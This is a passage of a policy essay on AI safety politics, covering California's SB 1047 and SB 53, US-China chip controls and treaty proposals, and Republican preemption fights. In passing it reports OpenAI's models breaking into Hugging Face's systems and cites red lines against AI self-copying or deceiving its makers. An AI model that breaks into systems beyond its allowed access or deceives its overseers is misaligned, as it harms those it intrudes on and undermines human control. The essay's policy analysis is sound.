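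Most of the changes that made the bill friendlier to business came later, under pressure from companies and legislators. Mowshowitz and Alexander, two of the field's leading libertarians, would have chosen a stronger bill. Mowshowitz welcomed several of the changes, including the removal of the price rules, but thought the danger justified stricter rules. Alexander thought the sponsors had already watered the bill down "pretty hard".

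The threat model explains the bill's narrow scope at least as well as politics does. Someone who fears models more capable than any that exist today has little reason to regulate small ones. The same fear explains why the bill regulated developers instead of users. Mowshowitz argued that once a dangerous model is available, no rule about how it may be used will stop terrorists, or the model itself. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball also warned against the use-based rules that Newsom seemed to prefer. Unlike Mowshowitz's argument, his didn't depend on believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. He objected that such rules could require paperwork from every business that tried something new with AI.

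### The choice of allies after the veto

Some disappointed supporters threatened to return with a tougher bill and new allies. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether they should join a "popular front" with unions, actors, AI ethics researchers and campaigners against disinformation. Ball urged them not to. He described AI safety as broadly pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical of massive state intervention, and he feared it would become "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested splitting SB 1047 into separate bills on transparency, audits and whistleblowers.

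Despite his libertarian leanings, Alexander was willing to consider the left's offer. The socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had both published articles supporting the bill, and he thought the AI safety field's opposition to large companies had finally answered the charge that it worked for them. A socialist effective altruist wrote the *Jacobin* article, so it was less of a breakthrough than it seemed. Alexander compared a pact with socialists to the wartime alliance against the Nazis, and proposed taking whichever side's deal was better on AI. He doubted that Ball could deliver a deal, since opponents had ignored every earlier concession.

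The field took something from both. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had the support of unions and other left-leaning groups, but its contents were close to what Ball had suggested. Alexander had asked whether there were hidden opponents who would accept a slightly weaker bill, and Newsom, at least, turned out to be one.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier models, and Wiener drew on their work when he expanded SB 53 in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic supported it. The state Senate had passed an early version by 37 to 0, with all ten Republicans in favour (the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)). That version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, so the vote is weak evidence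 that Republicans supported the provisions added later. The Assembly approved the full bill by 45 to 7 that September, two months after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such state laws (The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025)).

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The table compares the main duties under both laws with those in SB 1047. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for New York's final rules.

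| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
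| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Maximum first penalty | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 had allowed $10 million until shortly before it passed. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists other late concessions: contractors lost their whistleblower protection, some incidents became reportable only if they caused harm, and companies had to give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments of models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. SB 53's revenue test also lets a new company with billions from investors but few customers avoid the heaviest duties. SB 1047 would have imposed those duties as soon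 as the company trained a large enough model.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which matters more than its smaller fines. Under SB 1047, a developer's safety protocol had to meet that standard. This ruled out the protocol that Mowshowitz joked Meta could submit under one of the bill's definitions, which consisted of laughing at safety before each release. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and penalises them for lying or breaking their own rules, but it sets almost no standard for how good those rules must be. A company with a weak plan can comply by publishing it honestly and following it, though victims of a catastrophe could still sue for negligence and use the plan as evidence.

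Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but restores one of the missing provisions. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can catch a company that ignores its own plan, which published documents alone may not reveal. They are much less useful against a bad plan unless the law gives them an outside standard to judge it by.

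## China: export controls, alliance strategies and proposals for a treaty

Effective altruists try to give equal weight to everyone's interests, wherever they live. Yet many people in the AI safety field support policies meant to keep the United States ahead of China. These hawks mostly argue that an American lead would leave time to make AI safe, or that a Chinese lead would spread dictatorship, not that Americans matter more. Others in the field think that trying to stay ahead makes a disaster more likely, and they want the two governments to agree to slow or stop AI development. Some want both export controls on chips and an agreement.

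### Equal concern for people in China

Peter Singer argued that anyone who ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond also ought to help a dying child on the other side of the world. By the same reasoning, a person in China matters as much as a person in the United States, and China has about four times as many people. A policy that denies China a useful technology, or makes war between the two countries more likely, therefore needs a large benefit to justify it.

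Hawks can defend their position on impartial grounds. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and to police ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and that better models would let it do so with far fewer human enforcers. The first victims would be Chinese, so someone who cares about Chinese people as much as about Americans could want American companies to stay ahead in order to protect people in China.

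The claim that a Chinese lead would endanger everyone else needs a further argument. An EA Forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. An impartial person would also have to ask what the United States might do with an overwhelming lead.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training a leading model takes a huge number of these chips, and very few companies can design or manufacture them, so restricting their sale is an obvious way to hold back a rival. The first rules covered only chips that had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, designed one with slower connections that it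 could still sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that engineers soon found ways to train models on the slower chips. A second set of rules stopped sales of those chips in 2023.

The socialist magazine *Jacobin*'s *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to Biden's White House to promote an arms race. An earlier *Jacobin* article, which *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China* summarised for the EA Forum, called longtermists key players in the decision on export controls and named Eric Schmidt among the people pressing for them.

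Before joining the White House, Jason Matheny founded the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. In 2021 one of its researchers, Saif Khan, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The think tank's defenders reply that it was known for calming fears about China, because its early research found Chinese AI less advanced than many officials believed. But people who believe China is behind may still support controls to keep it behind.

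The administration also had its own military and economic reasons, which required no belief in an AI catastrophe. A few weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Ordinary effective altruists seem to have had little to do with the decision. A week after the announcement, poppinfresh (2022) was still explaining the rules to the EA Forum in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* and listing open questions about their effect on existential risk.

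### "Situational Awareness" and the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known case for an American victory over China in AI, a 165-page essay series called *Situational Awareness* (2024). He had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's grant programme and then on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence. He thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A company could then run millions of copies and perhaps make a decade of AI progress in a year. He thought whichever country controlled the result would have a decisive military advantage.

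Aschenbrenner concluded that AI companies had to guard their secrets much better, or China could steal whatever they discovered. He expected the US government to take over AI development in something like the Manhattan Project. He argued that a lead over China of two years instead of two months would give the government time to deal with safety problems. He wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits, once the US lead was clear. Ivanka Trump recommended his essays in a post on X, as AE Studio noted in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.

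Amodei proposed something similar that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off giving up the competition.

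ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Amodei how he could reconcile export controls with his years of warnings about AI races. He answered that if America and China were level, neither could be careful without falling behind. If America were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and only speeding up takes away time it needs for safety. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

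He was sceptical of treaties. He said American companies can trust each other to follow a law because a court can punish them all, but no court has authority over both the United States and China. He guessed that agreements might make things 10% safer, and thought only compelling evidence of danger to every country would achieve more. He advised people who wanted a pause to make finding that evidence their "number one task".

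By May 2026 Anthropic was asking for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *2028* it cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study finding that tighter controls could leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies. These figures support the claim that controls can work, but they don't show that a government with a large lead would use it to work on safety, the part of the argument that matters most to people worried about extinction.

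Critics have other objections to the entente. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that countries outside it would have little reason to accept its rules or inspectors. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard complains that Amodei never explains what "leading" means. China could have worse models and still use AI in more factories. Bauschard also fears that if the American advantage grew, China might attack Taiwan before it lost the chance.

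### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who had helped write SB 1047, proposed a different plan with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and worked for the Pentagon. The three argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival would otherwise either dominate everyone or lose control of the superintelligence. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

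Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a government could respond to a rival's superintelligence project by spying on it, then corrupting a training run or hacking a datacentre's power supply, and bombing the building if nothing else worked. If both sides expected this, they argued, neither would have much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They wanted governments to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build datacentres away from cities. They rejected Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project because China would detect it and have good reason to attack it. They still wanted America to compete, by making more of its own chips and tracking where they went.

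The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, but a government trying to prevent a superintelligence would have to strike before one existed, relying on what its spies could learn about another country's software. The government might bomb an ordinary project, or miss a dangerous one that didn't need a conspicuous building. Yudkowsky also accepts airstrikes on datacentres, but he wants a treaty first, so that every country knows what is forbidden.

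### Dialogues and draft treaties

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should ever cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its makers. None of the scientists could commit a government or company to them. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025.

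Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to go much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four futures: an American race for control, mutual sabotage, light regulation like today's, and the institute's preference, an "Off Switch". Governments would first build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They could then impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could proceed without a catastrophe.

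Later in 2025 the institute's researchers drafted a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, and require monitoring of any cluster of more than about 16 leading chips. It would also restrict research that could make small training runs more dangerous. The researchers conceded that the treaty would deprive the world of some useful AI, require America to give up its lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

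Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, prefers a verified slowdown. According to the summary of his plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large datacentres that governments could declare. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it was doing so. Monitoring equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new datacentre.

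Kokotajlo also planned what to do in case the deal collapsed. Each side would hold a kill switch for the other's new computers, or the two countries would build their datacentres in third countries, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new computers without attacking its territory. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder agreement that would only limit how many gigawatts of new datacentres each country could build. Inspectors could check this more easily, but it would not limit improvements in software.

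### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the hawks are helping to cause the race they describe. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, an EA Forum post, warns that loose language about rivalry encourages people to expect conflict. A commenter on AE Studio's post wrote that China had shown no interest in racing, so American hawks were competing with nobody. Other effective altruists see export controls as a declaration of hostility. They argue that once the two economies separate, each country has less to lose and more to gain from an arms race.

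These critics are partly right. American officials quote Chinese ambitions to justify spending, and Chinese officials can quote American ambitions to do the same. But Anthropic points out that China's big programmes to make its own chips began years before the 2022 controls, so the controls can't have caused them. It is harder to tell whether China's leaders also want superintelligence. AE Studio reported that several China experts thought Xi Jinping sincerely cared about AI safety, but warned readers to be somewhat sceptical of official statements.

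### When racing pays and when restraint does

Katja Grace's game, in which building AI might destroy everything, left out two of the hawks' concerns: a single leader may be more careful than two close rivals, and one country may cheat. The table below, whose figures are invented, accounts for the first. Each country values leading in AI at 100, sharing the technology at 60, living under its rival's lead at 20, and a catastrophe at zero. Each payoff is the value of an outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

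| One country's payoff | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 10% | 80% |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country races | 95 | 50 |
| Only the rival races | 19 | 10 |
| Both race | 54 | 12 |

When the danger is low, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 95 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 54 instead of 19 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 54, although both would have preferred the 60 they would get by holding back. Promising to hold back wouldn't change this, but inspections could. If inspectors catch a country cheating early enough for the other to join the race, the cheater gets 54 instead of 95. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught that early is more than about 85%.

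When the danger is high, each country does best by doing what the other does. Holding back is better if the rival holds back (60 against 50), and racing is slightly better if the rival races (12 against 10). A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival will too. Inspections are useful mainly to reassure each country that the other is holding back.

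Whether to race also depends on how bad it would be to live under the rival's lead. If that outcome is worth 50 instead of 20, a country in the high-danger column gets 25 when only the rival races, which is more than the 12 it would get by racing too. It should therefore hold back whatever the rival does. So two people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about racing because one is more afraid of the Chinese government.

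### Where hawks and treaty advocates disagree

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree most about what a lead would make possible. Amodei thinks a careful company with some extra months could probably make its systems safe. Yudkowsky expects anyone who builds superintelligence soon to lose control of it, so it hardly matters to him which country builds it. He thinks a six-month delay in China is worth having only if it leads to a longer delay everywhere.

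They also disagree about whether a treaty could arrive in time. Arms control usually takes years of negotiation, and many people in the field expect dangerous systems sooner than that. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a faster scenario, in which an emergency meeting with the president is followed by a hurried deal that relies on whatever tools exist by then. On that view, work on inspections is useful now even if neither government wants a treaty.

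Chip controls could help with a treaty. Governments need to know where chips are to stop smuggling, and treaty inspectors would need the same information to verify compliance. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions. The main objection is that controls could make China less willing to reach an agreement, since it may see them as an attempt to keep it poor. Supporters reply that dropping the controls without getting anything in return would do little to make a deal more likely. Nobody has good evidence either way, because the two governments have never seriously negotiated over the pace of AI development.

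### The chip-sale disputes of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump first reversed course on chips with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. The chip was poor for training models but good for running them. Amodei had called for a ban early in 2025, and the Trump administration blocked sales that April. It allowed them again in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that America was better off having China depend on American chips than do without them.

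Amodei had told ChinaTalk that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, which he thought would be too late to matter because the contest would be decided between 2026 and 2030. If he is right about the timing, Huang's argument fails even if its economics are sound. But if powerful AI takes much longer, the main effect of the controls may have been to help Huawei find customers.

In December 2025 Trump also agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Zvi Mowshowitz, who usually defends free markets, called this unwise. On the EA Forum, alesziegler wrote that many people whose judgement they respected thought the decision was very bad for humanity, but that the arguments "just don't make sense". The post suggests that by then supporting chip controls was normal in the community and that dissenters felt they had to explain themselves.

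Congress began to act on chip exports in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that legislators were pushing at least four bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. Huang resigned and was answering questions on Capitol Hill by early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

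On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Sales of the older H200 would still be allowed case by case. The bills existed before the scandal, but the case of a suspected spy advanced them more in a month than warnings about superintelligence had all year.

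### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, contrasted this with the essay Amodei published on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change: AI was now speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He proposed three steps:

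- outside evaluators working inside every leading company
- common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance

Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. But Amodei put a condition on the second step. Any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). That May, Anthropic had estimated the lead at several months or more. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, so his condition may rule out most of the delay he wanted unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

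The condition may be stricter than it needs to be. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Anthropic says these companies keep up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If so, a six-month American delay would shorten the lead by less than six months. America also has about ten times as much computing power as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A rule that made American training 1% more expensive would reduce that advantage to about 9.9 to one.

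Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that there could be guardrails, but he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, is on the other side of the debate but has raised nearly the same point. It asked why four executives who say they fear AI can't arrange a pause among themselves, and whether any of them could contact Xi.

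Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, starting in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither side promised to slow down. The day after Xi's visit ended, Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and shouldn't cooperate with China on AI, because "we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

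Amodei welcomed the incident channel in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for both coordination with China and strict export controls, and still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Democracy, influence and money

A sincere preference for democracy probably explains part of the hawks' position. Most people in the field are left-liberals, and the entente resembles the alliances that liberals have supported since the Second World War. But many of the entente's critics on the EA Forum are left-liberals too, and Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, is a conservative Republican. Mowshowitz opposed free trade in chips, although libertarian principles would favor it.

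The wish to be heard in Washington also influences these positions. One commenter on AE Studio's post, who favours international agreements, warned that proposals with a "kum ba yah" tone sound naive to officials of both parties. The commenter recommended arguing from American interests, as Ronald Reagan did when he negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union. AE Studio had already found that Chinese theft of AI secrets was a persuasive subject with Republicans. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that chip controls and similar measures "have felt like all that was possible".

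The hawks weren't simply deferring to the government, though. From the middle of 2025, anyone who wanted strict chip controls was disagreeing with the president. Anthropic kept asking for them, and in December 2025 it sent Tarun Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official, to tell a Senate committee that even Biden had acted too slowly.

Critics of Anthropic suspect commercial motives. Shultz calls distillation a business problem that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. Limits on Chinese competitors would help the company, and an industry-wide slowdown could preserve its lead. The suspicion is fair, but it applies at least as well to the other side, since Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake. Anthropic's profits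 also cannot explain why Mowshowitz or the Georgetown researchers wanted controls.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in April 2024, and both expected AI to take over AI research within a few years. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win the race with China and negotiate from strength, while Kokotajlo wants a verified deal before either country reaches that point. Nothing known about their party politics explains the difference. Aschenbrenner thought that aligning superintelligence was a solvable problem if the leader had time to work on it, and Kokotajlo is much less confident that the leader would stop to use that time.

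## Federal preemption and the approach to Republicans

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. AI safety groups helped defeat it, but they depended on Republicans who were mostly worried about children, musicians and the power of technology companies. The field has since spent money and effort trying to get Republicans to share its worries. Its members disagree about how to do this, and about what they would accept in exchange for giving up state laws like California's.

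### The ten-year moratorium

When Congress preempts (overrides) state laws, it usually replaces them with federal rules, but the 2025 plan to preempt state AI laws included none. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute had proposed the idea a year earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending bill, so quietly that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it was there.

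The Senate was considering the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with little bearing on the budget. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional broadband funding (Inside Privacy). The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this, but opponents now warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in the new bill. Axios (2025) said the tactic had backfired.

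Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states objected. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organised the governors' letter. In it, the governors praised Trump's bill but rejected a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and the vice president could break a tie, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf names Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as rebels. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee would be the fourth. She didn't want to lose her state's laws protecting children and musicians from AI.

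On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would help with her bill on children's online safety. That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exceptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office the same day. By Monday night she had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

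Cruz also voted for the amendment, since he could see that he had lost. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin therefore overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium, which might have survived by a vote or two a day earlier.

### Credit for the defeat

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobbying group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, says in its *Success Stories* that it "led the campaign". It collected more than 25,000 signatures and coordinated a letter from 260 state lawmakers of both parties. Davis credited his own group and Bannon's podcast. In a quotation that the Dallas Express repeated, he said Google and Meta had the "amnesty in the bag" on Monday morning, until his group and the podcast "sprang into action". According to PBS, Sanders thought Blackburn had led the effort.

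These claims are compatible. LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to change her mind, and Bannon and Davis could threaten her with angry Republican voters, which no AI safety group could have done. Because all this happened within about a day, the timing doesn't show which mattered more. Davis also says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, while David Sacks and other officials were pressing for the moratorium. Axios (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium. Republican senators could therefore oppose it without openly defying him.

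Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* is the most careful assessment. On the Monday before the moratorium failed, the journalist who wrote it had complained that the AI safety field kept losing every major policy fight, and he had to take that back within 24 hours. He gives Encode, ARI and LawAI a lot of credit but calls the result a victory for opponents of technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to give up state laws on extreme risks as long as she thought children and musicians were protected. The journalist bets that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

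He is probably right about Blackburn, but some of the populists had fears closer to the AI safety field's own. Salon (2025) described a right-wing dread of the "singularity", the point at which AI starts to improve itself uncontrollably, and quoted Bannon on it. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying states' hands was potentially dangerous. But the public argument was mostly about other matters, and Thierer thought Republican "animus" towards big technology companies had been decisive. Many conservatives had not forgiven those companies for removing posts about COVID-19 and elections.

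The safety groups were most useful as organisers. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours that a colleague runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, among them conservatives, singers in Nashville and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. She doubts they would all have found each other otherwise. She also said it is much easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind a common proposal.

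On this evidence, governors and populists made it safe for Republican senators to rebel, and the safety groups helped most when Blackburn was about to let the moratorium pass. If the populists had stayed out, LawAI's analysis would probably not have been enough to stop it.

### Preemption by executive order and by bill

The moratorium's supporters tried again within months, and from 2026 legislators began to offer federal rules in return.

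| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, mid-2025 | Ten-year ban, then five years with exceptions | None |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | A similar ban | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading companies twice a year |
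| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models |

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, worked with Cruz to get preemption into the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) reported that Trump threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to cut off their federal funding. Republican leaders dropped the measure in December. The defence bill had nothing to do with broadband grants, so Cruz's tactical mistake can't fully explain the earlier defeat. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that opposition to a ban with no strong federal alternative held the coalition together.

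Trump then signed an executive order that carried out much of his threat. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied mostly on the courts and on states' fear of losing money. It also called for a national law that would leave states' child-safety rules alone. The administration seems to have included that exemption because the issue had changed Blackburn's mind.

The House draft of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Encode and ARI had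 joined progressive groups such as Indivisible and Public Citizen in a petition urging Trahan not to cosponsor any ban on state AI laws.

This draft is a partial test of Transformer's bet, because it targeted laws about AI development, which the safety field cares about most. The bet doesn't look good so far, since many of the old opponents objected anyway. But the loudest opponents this time were on the left, and it isn't clear that populist Republicans would fight as hard for laws on AI development as they did for laws protecting children.

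Senate negotiators went further in the September draft. They wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, a provision California had given up after the veto of SB 1047, and to let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Advocates who had opposed preemption in 2025 because it offered nothing in return now had to decide how much federal regulation would be enough for them to accept it.

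### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio, the alignment company whose survey found few conservatives, started talking to Republicans in 2024, before Trump won. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes meetings with representatives of the House's AI task force, senior congressional staff and researchers at influential think tanks.

The company's staff began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about how AI models work inside and how reliably models improve with more computing power. They held back specific proposals until listeners understood how powerful AI might become. They report that this consistently produced "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments, after which the Republicans began suggesting policies themselves, including more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon.

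AE Studio used three main arguments:

- Conservatives want to preserve what civilisation has built, and keeping AI from disempowering humanity is the most basic form of preservation.
- America does not win a race by building an AI that it can't control, which would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would.
- Alignment research can make AI more useful, so safety need not slow anyone down.

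The last argument, that making an AI safe also makes it better, is the most convenient and the least certain. If it is true, companies will do the work willingly and nobody needs to regulate them. AE Studio hopes that techniques with both effects exist, and it doubts that a Republican government would accept any others. But many people in the field think that safety will take extra time, and a politician who has been promised otherwise may feel misled when it does.

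AE Studio's account warrants some caution. AE Studio doesn't say how many meetings it held or how many people were unmoved, and an "oh shit" moment in a meeting doesn't show how someone would vote. Its main request was for a government research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project for neglected approaches to alignment, which AE Studio admits is the kind of research it does. It is also easier to ask Republicans to fund research than to restrain companies, so success with the first request is little evidence that the second would succeed.

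### Miller's talk and the conservative project

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist active in effective altruism, spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. He then posted about the speech for a community where few people would have attended such a conference. National conservatives care more about nation, family and religion than about free markets, and many distrust Silicon Valley. This made them a more promising audience for a speech about restraining AI companies than the party's business wing, which had backed the moratorium.

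Other groups put conservatives in charge. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that has advertised to both left and right. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he joined Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies in asking the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Their request went further than anything in Biden's order.

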